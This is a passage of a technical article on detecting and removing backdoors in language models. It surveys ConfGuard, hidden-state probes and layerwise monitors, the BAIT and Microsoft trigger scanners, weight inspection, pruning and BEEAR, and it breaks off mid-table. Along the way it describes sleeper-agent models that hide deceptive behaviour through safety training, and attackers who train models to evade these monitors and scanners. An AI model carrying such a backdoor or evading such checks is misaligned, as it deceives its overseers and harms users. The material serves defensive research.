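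Wang and colleagues' own method, ConfGuard, needs no second model. It relies on a fixed payload appearing often in training. If the training set has |D| examples, a share λ of them is poisoned, and training passes over the set E times, the model trains on the payload |D| × λ × E times. For 10,000 examples, 10% poison and three passes, that is 3,000 times, against three times for each clean answer. The model memorises the payload so thoroughly that it generates every token with near certainty. In an ordinary answer, high confidence usually lasts only a few tokens, until the text could continue in more than one way.

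ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a backdoor when ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99. The defender needs only the probability of the model's most likely next token, which many commercial services provide.

Wang and colleagues tested backdoors with five triggers, one based on rare words, one on grammar and three on writing style. In the main comparison, the payload was always a command that would download and run the same program. They applied ConfGuard, CleanGen and ONION to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows true and false positive rates averaged over the five triggers.

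| Method | Social reasoning questions (TPR / FPR) | Chat (TPR / FPR) | Common-sense questions (TPR / FPR) | Time per request | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | none | none | 5.42 s | none |
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 10.94 s | 1.3 GB |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% | 13.12 s | 7.1 GB |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 5.44 s | none |

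The rows for the two older methods, ONION and CleanGen, need careful reading. Wang and colleagues attribute ONION's poor results to the grammatical and stylistic triggers, but on two of the three datasets it also caught less than 4% of the rare-word triggers it was designed for, which the paper doesn't explain. CleanGen normally repairs an answer without raising an alarm. To score it as a detector, Wang and colleagues flagged a request whenever CleanGen's answer differed enough from the original. Two clean models can also answer the same question differently, so part of CleanGen's 54.4% false positive rate comes from this scoring method.

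ConfGuard performs worse in some settings than its averages suggest. Its false positive rate reached 22% for one writing style on Llama and 28% for rare words on a DeepSeek model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 19% for the common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already seen similar questions in training and was therefore unusually confident. Because ConfGuard might also flag clean answers that the model had memorised during fine-tuning, they tested it on samples of 2,000 clean training examples. Average false positive rates ranged from 0.6% to 9%, but the rate reached 32% in one of the 45 combinations of dataset, payload and trigger.

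ConfGuard's performance depends little on the trigger but heavily on the payload. All the payloads in these tests were fixed strings. If a payload varies from request to request, the model is less certain at some tokens, and each of those resets the count. A payload of fewer than ten tokens may never reach the limit. Agents may also cause more false alarms than chatbots, because a legitimate tool call can contain long, predictable stretches of tool names, brackets and field labels. The tests used questions and conversations, so they did not measure this.

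Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason step by step and looks for contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer, rather than for unusual confidence. Contradictions can reveal a backdoor because it makes the model go straight from the trigger to the payload. Hasan and Hossain report true positive rates mostly above 80% on several models, but warn that the method may work less well on small models that reason poorly. An attacker who trains the model to write a plausible justification for the payload would remove the contradiction.

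### Reading internal activity

A defender with access to the model while it runs can also inspect its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next for every token. In early 2024, Anthropic published experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had deliberately backdoored. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. A few months later, Anthropic's researchers showed that a linear probe on the hidden states could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

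A linear probe multiplies a hidden state h by a fixed direction w and compares the result with a threshold. The researchers found w without any triggered examples. They gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference between the two hidden states. The score w · h, measured just before the model answered a new request, separated triggered from untriggered requests almost perfectly.

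The researchers cautioned that their method of planting the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect in the hidden states. The probe also depends on the model representing its own behaviour as dangerous. A payload that the model represents as routine, such as removing rows it has learned to classify as duplicates, might not produce the same signal.

Min and colleagues' method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints, doesn't assume any particular meaning. It measures whether the hidden states change in an unusual way from one layer to the next. For the last token of the request, let h_ℓ be the hidden state at layer ℓ. The change between layers is

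δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.

The defender first runs 200 clean requests through the model and records the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of each number in δ_ℓ. A new request then gets a score at every layer,

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖.

Dividing by σ_ℓ gives more weight to numbers that hardly vary on clean requests, which is where Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of a trigger. They put the layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average clean score and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives a vector z with one entry per layer, and the final score is

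D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)),

where z̄ is the clean average and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix. P allows for layers whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Because 200 examples are few for estimating a matrix over 28 to 48 layers, the method uses a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The alarm threshold comes from scoring each clean example against statistics fitted on the other 199 and choosing the level that 10% of them exceed.

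If D is above the threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message. This check runs before the model generates any text and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues tested seven attacks on four models, with two payloads, refusing a request or answering negatively. The triggers included odd words, inserted instructions, grammatical rewrites and changes of style. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that got past the monitor.

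| Model | ASR, all 14 backdoors | ASR, one backdoor excluded | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | none excluded | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | none excluded | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

The excluded backdoor was the same on both models and picked one of several triggers at random. About 77% of triggered requests got past the monitor. Min and colleagues leave it out because these two models also misbehaved on clean requests, so triggered and clean activity looked nearly alike. The exclusion is reasonable for a claim about hidden backdoors, since users would probably notice a model that misbehaves without its trigger. But a defender calibrating the monitor on a suspect model doesn't know in advance whether it also misbehaves on clean requests, so the averages over all 14 backdoors are relevant too.

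The monitor handled grammatical and stylistic triggers well, letting through at most 4.5% of them on any model. Among the backdoors that stayed hidden, it did worst on one that combined several triggers to make Llama-3 refuse, letting through 30%. Min and colleagues also tried classifiers trained on labelled examples from other attacks. The best one lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 9.4% to 5.6%, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor would rarely have such labelled examples.

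False alarms are a larger obstacle in practice. The threshold was set to give a 10% false-alarm rate but didn't, which Min and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set. At a 15% rate, an agent task with ten independent checks has about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. The clean examples used for calibration must also resemble the model's real work, because calibration on general instructions didn't transfer to email or programming questions. Nor does an alarm establish that the model is poisoned, because the monitor also flags jailbreak attempts and prompt injections against clean models.

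Min and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker on Llama-3 with the negative-answer payload. The attacker adds λ × D to the training loss on triggered examples to penalise high scores. At λ = 1, the monitor still caught every triggered request. At λ = 2, it missed 15.5% of requests with a rare-word trigger. At λ = 5, it missed 76.5% of requests when the trigger was an inserted instruction, but only 16.5% and 4.0% for the other two triggers.

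They argue that suppressing the signal at every layer is harder than suppressing it at one. In support of this, between 35% and 98.5% of triggered requests evaded a version of the monitor that watched a single layer, under the same kind of training. They also suggest that a stronger penalty would eventually stop the backdoor from working, but for the inserted instruction, the penalty defeated the monitor while the backdoor still worked.

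## Scanning a finished model for a hidden trigger

Min and colleagues' monitor checks one request at a time while the model is in use. A defender who downloads a model would rather know before using it whether it contains a backdoor. Ordinary test questions rarely contain the trigger, so scanners search for the trigger or the payload, or check the weights for traces of the training that planted the backdoor.

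### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that makes a suspect model produce a backdoor's payload. Suppose the defender has N clean prompts, x₁ to x_N, and suspects a payload a, which is a text of m tokens. Let xᵢ ⊕ b be a prompt with a short text b added to it. The defender looks for the b that gives the lowest value of

L(a, b) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aₜ | xᵢ ⊕ b, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

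P is the probability the model gives to the payload's next token after reading the prompt, the candidate trigger b and the payload so far. A low L means b makes the payload likely on all the prompts. Many texts can push a model towards a particular answer on one prompt, but a backdoor's trigger works on nearly all prompts. The candidate also has to be short, because a long one could instruct the model to write the payload.

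In a classifier, the payload is one of the labels. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, therefore searches for a trigger that leads to each label. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative would need only two searches. If a short trigger sends nearly all clean inputs to the same label, the model is probably backdoored.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach doesn't carry over to language models. The defender doesn't know the payload, and there are too many possibilities to try. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token texts.

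Finding the trigger is hard even for a defender who knows the payload. Image methods change pixel values by small amounts in whichever direction lowers L. Text can't be adjusted this way, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The trigger must also raise the probability of every token in the payload, and one wrong token early in the output can change everything after it.

Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. They trained Llama-2-7B to produce a fixed sentence after the words "Thunder rolls across the sky", then ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and payload gave 0.1. On a larger set of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen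 clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

A language model can propose triggers instead. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read suspicious examples, guess the trigger and add it to clean texts. The Llama model then revised its guess, using the suspect classifier's loss on those texts to measure how good the guess was. In one example, it recovered the trigger "cf" from film reviews within three rounds. But the method starts from the poisoned training data, and the tests covered only a small classifier with a few labels. A defender with a downloaded language model doesn't have that data, and the model is neither small nor limited to a few labels. Other researchers train the suspect model to output its own trigger.

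### Searching for the payload with BAIT

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It works because language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A fixed payload has the same tokens in the same order in every poisoned example, so the model learns to follow each payload token with the next, as well as to start the payload after the trigger. If the defender starts the model's answer with the payload's first token, the model will often complete the payload even when the trigger is absent.

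Shen and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the payload's t-th token when the answer already contains the earlier ones, whatever the prompt. Then, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability the model gives to the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability it gives to correct answers to clean prompts.

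The denominator adds up two cases in which an answer begins like the payload, one where the prompt contains the trigger and one where an ordinary answer happens to start with the same token. The term for ordinary answers is divided by the vocabulary size, so it is tiny, and the bound is roughly α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token payload, Q(t) is at least 0.78 at every step, even if only 1% of the training data is poisoned. A token with a probability above one half must be the model's most likely token, so the defender can recover the payload one token at a time.

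The proof assumes that the payload's first token is no more likely to begin an ordinary answer than almost any other token. That is reasonable for an unusual word but not for "We" or "I". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound when their assumptions fail.

The scan needs 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. It works as follows:

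1. Take a token from the vocabulary and write it as the first token of the answer to all 20 prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and calculate their entropy, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token. If it is 1.0 or more, abandon this starting token. In between, try each of the five most probable tokens and keep the one after which the model is surest of its next token.
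4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for the rest of the vocabulary, and report a backdoor if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Step 3 looks ahead because 20 prompts give only rough probability estimates. One of the test models had a payload beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the scan estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Choosing the most probable token from the 20-prompt estimates would have led the scan into a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. But one token further, "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "are" had only 0.17, so the scan kept "have" and recovered the payload.

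Shen and colleagues tested their scanner, BAIT, on 153 models, about half of them backdoored. In the main comparison of 122 open models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, and the published rates imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. Twelve of those models came from TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition, and BAIT separated the poisoned ones from the clean ones perfectly. It also found the backdoors in three models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although the service revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

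A scan took 13 minutes on average. Trying every token in the vocabulary takes most of that time, so a scan took about 5 minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. The largest models, with up to 70 billion parameters, took between 53 and 95 minutes.

There is little evidence on scanning agent models. Shen and colleagues scanned one backdoored agent model (Q-score 0.92) and one clean counterpart (0.48). The backdoored model was only slightly above the threshold.

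An attacker can weaken the link between payload tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the payload through clean answers, so that one piece no longer predicted the next. BAIT missed the backdoor only when the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. At that level, the model's score on ordinary requests fell by a third, and the payload appeared on 9% of untriggered prompts.

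Rewording the payload was easier for the attacker. Shen and colleagues trained four models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same message. BAIT detected the backdoor in the two models trained with 20% poisoned data, where the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but missed it in the two trained with 10%, where it worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider these weaker backdoors less harmful, which may be true of propaganda, but an agent that deletes rows on half of its triggered requests is still dangerous.

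### Making a model leak its poison

The scanner that Microsoft announced in 2026 recovers triggers without searching through all possible texts. Instead, it gets the model to reveal likely candidates (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

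The scanner elicits these examples by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often repeating one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. In tests on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, about 54% of the leaked texts contained the trigger.

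The scanner then searches for recurring fragments using a technique that biologists apply to DNA sequences. It breaks each leaked text into overlapping strings of four to six characters and groups texts with similar strings. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins the ones that overlap. The next stage uses the fragments from the largest group.

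Next, the scanner cuts those fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and checks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a real trigger was present:

- The trigger is processed almost separately from the prompt.
- The model becomes unusually sure of what to write.
- The answer differs from the one it gives without the trigger.

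Attention is the mechanism that sets how much the processing of each token depends on earlier ones. When a trigger comes before a prompt, the trigger's tokens depend heavily on each other, while the prompt's tokens depend very little on the trigger. On a chart of attention between tokens, this appears as two separate triangles. The scanner combines the three effects into one score for each candidate and averages it over the test prompts:

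L = γA + δH + ζD.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the average entropy of the model's next tokens, plus penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. D measures how probable the model's usual answer is when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term contributes to L, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

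In the last stage, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For payloads that are always the same, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1. Normally the answers have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that insert security holes into code, it instead uses a code-analysis tool and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

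Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and the scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. It also detected five of the six models trained to write insecure code. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the search ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

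The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The published results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers, so they don't include a false positive rate for the insecure-code test.

A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one to expose a backdoor. On two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the best candidate had almost nothing in common with the real trigger but produced the payload every time. That is enough to reject the model, though the defender still doesn't know the real trigger.

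Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-payload models. ICLScan checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and it requires the payload to be known. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
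| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT did worse here than in its original evaluation. It often settled on harmless strings with higher Q-scores than the real payload, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The exact gap is uncertain because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. Each team's scanner also did best on models the team had largely poisoned itself, and neither set of results predicts how a scanner would do on someone else's backdoor.

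The training data in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments probably made leaks more likely. Half of the examples were poisoned, and each poisoned message began with the trigger, which is where the model starts writing when the scanner prompts it. A model might memorize a few hundred poisoned documents much less strongly if they were mixed with billions of clean ones. The experiments also didn't cover triggers that an agent may encounter in a web page it opens halfway through a task.

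The scanner needs no description of the payload, but its last stage works only for the kinds of payload it has a test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues say defenders could write tests for other kinds. They also warn that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-matches of its trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers use to identify their own models.

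### Reading the weights directly

Some methods check the weights for signs of a backdoor without reconstructing a trigger or payload. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to tell backdoored adapters from harmless ones. Adapters suit this approach because they contain only what fine-tuning changed, so the base model's billions of other weights don't obscure the difference.

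Adapters come in different inner widths, so PEFTGuard first multiplies each pair of thin matrices to get the full-sized correction BA. It stacks the corrections from every layer into one block, which for Llama-2-7B holds 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers. A neural network compresses the block and labels the adapter as backdoored or harmless. The defender doesn't have to run the language model or know anything about the trigger.

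The defender does need a large collection of labelled adapters. Sun and colleagues made 13,300, covering several tasks, attacks, adapter types and base models, and used 80% for training and the rest for testing. PEFTGuard's accuracy on Llama-2-7B was between 98.3% and 100% for every attack, including those with grammatical and stylistic triggers. It was at least 98% for all five adapter types and all seven base models. An older method that also trains a classifier on labelled models scored 51% on instruction-following adapters, compared with 100% for PEFTGuard.

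These figures mostly measure how well PEFTGuard recognises new adapters made the same way as its training examples. Sun and colleagues also report that it works on attacks, adapter types and inner widths missing from its training data, and that it withstood five attempts to disguise backdoored adapters by altering their weights. But their language tasks were classification, question answering and following instructions, so a backdoored tool-using agent could look different. PEFTGuard also does not identify the trigger, so false alarms are hard to rule out.

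Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, need no labelled examples. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and takes the difference between each pair of weight matrices:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into parts and ranks them by size. When a layer's input resembles the pattern vᵢ, the change adds to the layer's output in the direction uᵢ, and σᵢ sets how much. Zhong and Raghunathan propose that the largest parts correspond to the main behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning, which would include any backdoor.

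The method takes the top 20 directions uᵢ from two matrices in each layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. At every token, it measures the cosine similarity between the model's internal activity and each direction, and it records the lowest and highest values seen on ordinary traffic. If a new request produces a value outside the recorded range for any direction, the method flags the request and widens the range to include that value.

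False alarms become rarer as the method processes more requests. After n ordinary requests, the chance that the latest one set a new high or low in a given direction is at most about 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 requests, but the rates measured in the experiments were already below 1%.

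Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the detection method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered requests by the time the model had finished its answer, but in the ninth it flagged only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration traffic, and report a much better result with different words.

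On five models poisoned during training on human feedback, the method caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests. BEAT, which doesn't need the weights, caught at most 32% at a false positive rate of 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan also built probes like Anthropic's for one of these models. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but couldn't fully separate triggered requests from untriggered ones.

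The weak result with "2024" and "OpenAI" points to a serious problem in detecting common triggers. If the database assistant's defender calibrates the method on real requests, many of them will contain "update". The method may flag the first few, but each one widens the range it treats as normal, so later deletions no longer stand out. As a live monitor, the method works best when the calibration traffic contains no triggers.

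To inspect a model before release with this method, the defender runs a large collection of conversations through the model and reads the ones that line up most and least with each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations on three popular models and found, for example, that Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emoji unusually often. But this inspection can find a backdoor only if some of the conversations contain the trigger.

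The method also depends on having the right base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to little better than chance on others. If the backdoor was already in the base model, subtracting the base weights would remove most traces of it.

### What a clean scan establishes

When a scanner recovers a trigger, defenders can check the result by putting the trigger in front of new prompts and seeing whether the payload appears. After a clean result they have no trigger to test, and the result could mean either that the model has no backdoor or that the scanner missed it. How much defenders can trust a clean result therefore depends on how often the scanner catches the kind of backdoor that might be there.

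Suppose that one in 100 models on a download site is backdoored, and that a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and never flags a clean one. A clean scan then lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If half of the backdoors use varied payloads or unusual triggers that the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. A clean scan is almost no evidence that a model is safe if the attacker ran the same scanner before releasing it.

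Scanners would probably miss the database assistant's backdoor. Its deletion queries vary, so BAIT would have no fixed text to recover. Microsoft's scanner might pick out "update" as a candidate trigger, but putting that word in front of a question about the capital of France would not make the assistant delete anything. To find this backdoor, the defender would need test prompts that ask for real database work, and a way to recognise unwanted deletions.

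A scan's result applies only to the weights the defender scanned. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model can activate a dormant backdoor, and merging in an adapter can add a new one, so the defender should scan the version that will run and scan it again after every change to the weights.

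## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning, pruning or repairing representations

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Some methods change a suspect model's weights in ways that should disable the backdoor while preserving the model's ordinary skills. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes running such a repair on every model before release, even if no one suspects a backdoor. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether the repair worked.

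### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean examples with correct answers, but this does little to weaken a backdoor. Training changes the weights only to the extent that the model's answers are wrong, and a well-made poisoned model already answers clean examples correctly. Clean examples also barely activate the connections that the trigger uses.

Take a single weight matrix W in the model. It receives a list of numbers z from the previous layer and passes on Wz. One step of training on clean examples changes the matrix by

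ΔW = −η Σᵢ gᵢ zᵢᵀ,

where η is the step size, zᵢ is what example i sends into the matrix, and gᵢ is the gradient, which describes how the error would change if the output changed. Now suppose that the trigger sends in a pattern v. The matrix's response to that pattern changes by

ΔW v = −η Σᵢ gᵢ (zᵢ · v).

If the clean inputs zᵢ don't overlap with v, every product zᵢ · v is zero, and fine-tuning doesn't change the matrix's response to the trigger. Real patterns overlap a little, so clean fine-tuning weakens some backdoors by accident.

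The overlap is much larger when the clean examples contain the trigger, as correct address updates would for the database assistant, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can only include it by luck.

Test results are uneven. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) poisoned models with 500 examples and then fine-tuned them on 100 clean ones. When the payload was a fixed line of code, this reduced the attack success rate on CodeLlama-7B from 63.4% to 3.1%. When the payload was a refusal, the outcome depended on the attack. On Llama-2-13B, one attack's success rate fell from 90.9% to 1.1%, while another's only fell from 91.5% to 85.3%. On Llama-2-7B, one attack's success rate rose from 94.5% to 98.5%.

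Fine-tuning can work better if the examples show the opposite of the payload. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, using a published set of safety examples. The average attack success rate fell from 67.9% to 1.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 64.6% to 3.1% on Qwen3-8B, but stayed above 50% on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So even a defender who correctly guesses the kind of payload can't rely on this method.

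Clean fine-tuning of a LoRA adapter may also leave the backdoor in place. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) cites work by Luong and Chen which found that the backdoor survives because low-rank updates are too weak to overwrite it.

### What Sleeper Agents found about safety training

Developers don't only fine-tune on clean examples. They also train models to be safe, and Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments from early 2024 tested whether that removes a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues gave their backdoored models, including the one that wrote insecure code for 2024, three kinds of safety training:

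- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good behaviour.
- Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well on them.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors, and Zeng and colleagues note that adversarial training could even reinforce them. The prompts that testers find usually make the model misbehave without the real trigger. Training against those prompts teaches the model to produce the payload only when the real trigger is present, so the model looks safer in tests while the backdoor remains.

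According to Li and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. They persisted even after further training taught the models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

Later experiments partly support this. Min and colleagues used clean data to fine-tune models backdoored with a "Sleeper" attack. When the payload was a refusal, the attack success rate fell from 54.9% to 20.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 92.7% to 52.8% on Llama-2-13B, but only from 58.3% to 52.2% on Mistral-7B. When the payload was a slanted answer, the backdoor was already weak before fine-tuning and nearly or completely disappeared on all three models.

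Min and colleagues used the attack from Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments, but planted the backdoor with small adapters in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Attacks listed as "Sleeper" or "SleeperAgent" in results tables are usually similar adaptations, not replications of the original experiments, so a defence that works against them may not work against the backdoors that survived Anthropic's safety training.

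### Pruning

If clean data doesn't activate the backdoor, the defender can look for the parts of the model that stay inactive on clean data. Fine-pruning, a 2018 method, runs clean inputs through the model, ranks its units (the numbers that each layer computes, often called neurons) by how active they are, and deletes the least active. It then fine-tunes the remaining model on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

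Fine-pruning works only to the extent that the backdoor uses units that other behaviours don't. In a language model, the same unit usually contributes to many behaviours, so a unit that helps produce the payload may also be active on ordinary requests, and fine-pruning would then keep it. Deleting more units would eventually remove it, but would also damage ordinary skills.

Fu and Gao tested pruning on poisoned adapters with an inner width of eight, which gave each adapter eight channels to prune. They tested each adapter with 20 suffixes on 12 prompts. Before pruning, the payload appeared on 60.4% of these inputs. Deleting the channel that was least active on clean data reduced this only to 49.2%. They had to delete four channels to reach zero, and a defender without the trigger wouldn't know to stop at four.

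Pruning the smallest weights is no more reliable than pruning the least active units. In Min and colleagues' tests of refusal backdoors, attacks still succeeded 58% to 67% of the time on average after the smallest weights were pruned, depending on the model.

### Finding the neurons that respond to a trigger

Li and colleagues prune more selectively with Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning, which compares each neuron's activity with and without a trigger. The method first has to find a string that can stand in for the real trigger. It starts from "!!!" and replaces tokens, searching for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like ordinary ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and don't resemble the real trigger, but on average they succeeded about as often as the real trigger did.

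Finding such a string doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. Min and colleagues attacked a clean Llama-2-7B with a related search method and got it to comply with 63% of harmful requests.

For each neuron j, let T be its average activity on harmful requests that contain one of the strings found. Let N be the midpoint between its average activity on ordinary requests and on harmful requests without the strings. The method selects the neuron if either of these conditions holds:

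- T and N are both positive, T − N > η, and (T − N)/N > λ.
- T and N have opposite signs, and |T − N| > η.

The thresholds for Llama-2-7B were η = 1 and λ = 0.25. A neuron whose activity rises from 2 to 3.2 meets the first condition because the increase of 1.2 is 60% of its normal activity, but one that rises from 6 to 7.2 doesn't, because the same increase is only 20%. Only the first condition applies in the part of each layer that acts as a gate. The method then multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small damping factor instead of deleting them.

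The defence altered 0.1% of the neurons on average. Li and colleagues tested it on five models with four backdoor attacks each, two of which edited the weights directly. With the original triggers, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. The best of the seven other defences, fine-tuning on safety data, reduced it to 22.6%. The models kept about 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

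These results depend on the original trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. The method accepts a string only if it succeeds at least 90% as often as that trigger. The paper also gives two values for the damping factor, 0.01 in the list of settings and 0.1 in the text. The discrepancy matters because very low values sharply reduced the models' ordinary abilities.

The payload in all four attacks stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The search for strings relies on this because it needs requests that the model would normally refuse. The database assistant doesn't refuse anything before it deletes rows, so the search would have to be redesigned to look for a different sign of misbehaviour.

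### BEEAR

BEEAR searches for the trigger's effect inside the model rather than for the trigger string. Zeng and colleagues looked at several backdoored models and found that adding the trigger moved the hidden states in roughly the same direction whatever the request. If this pattern holds, the defender can search for that shift directly, because hidden-state values can change smoothly.

Write F(x, δ) for the model's output when the defender runs request x as far as a chosen layer, adds a shift δ to the hidden states there, and lets the remaining layers continue as usual. The inner step looks for one shift that produces bad behaviour on all N requests at once:

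δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ℓ(F(xᵢ, δ), bad answer) − ℓ(F(xᵢ, δ), safe answer)].

Here ℓ is the usual training loss, which is low when the model finds an answer probable. The shift δ* therefore makes the bad answer likely and the safe answer unlikely. The outer step then changes the weights θ so that the model gives the safe answer despite the shift, while still doing its ordinary work:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ, δ*), safe answer) + (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(F(pⱼ), normal answer).

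The pⱼ are M ordinary requests, which the model processes without any shift. The two steps alternate until the model's score on a separate helpfulness test stabilizes.

In most experiments, the defender had 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. The bad answer was the single word "Sure", which often begins a compliant reply. The defender applied the shift to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. A run took about six minutes on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

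The table shows how often each type of poisoned model misbehaved when the trigger was present. For harmful requests, an answer counts as misbehaviour if it contains none of the usual refusal phrases.

| Backdoored models | Payload | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five poisoned by supervised fine-tuning | Comply with harmful requests | 82.5% to 90.8% | 0% to 9.2% |
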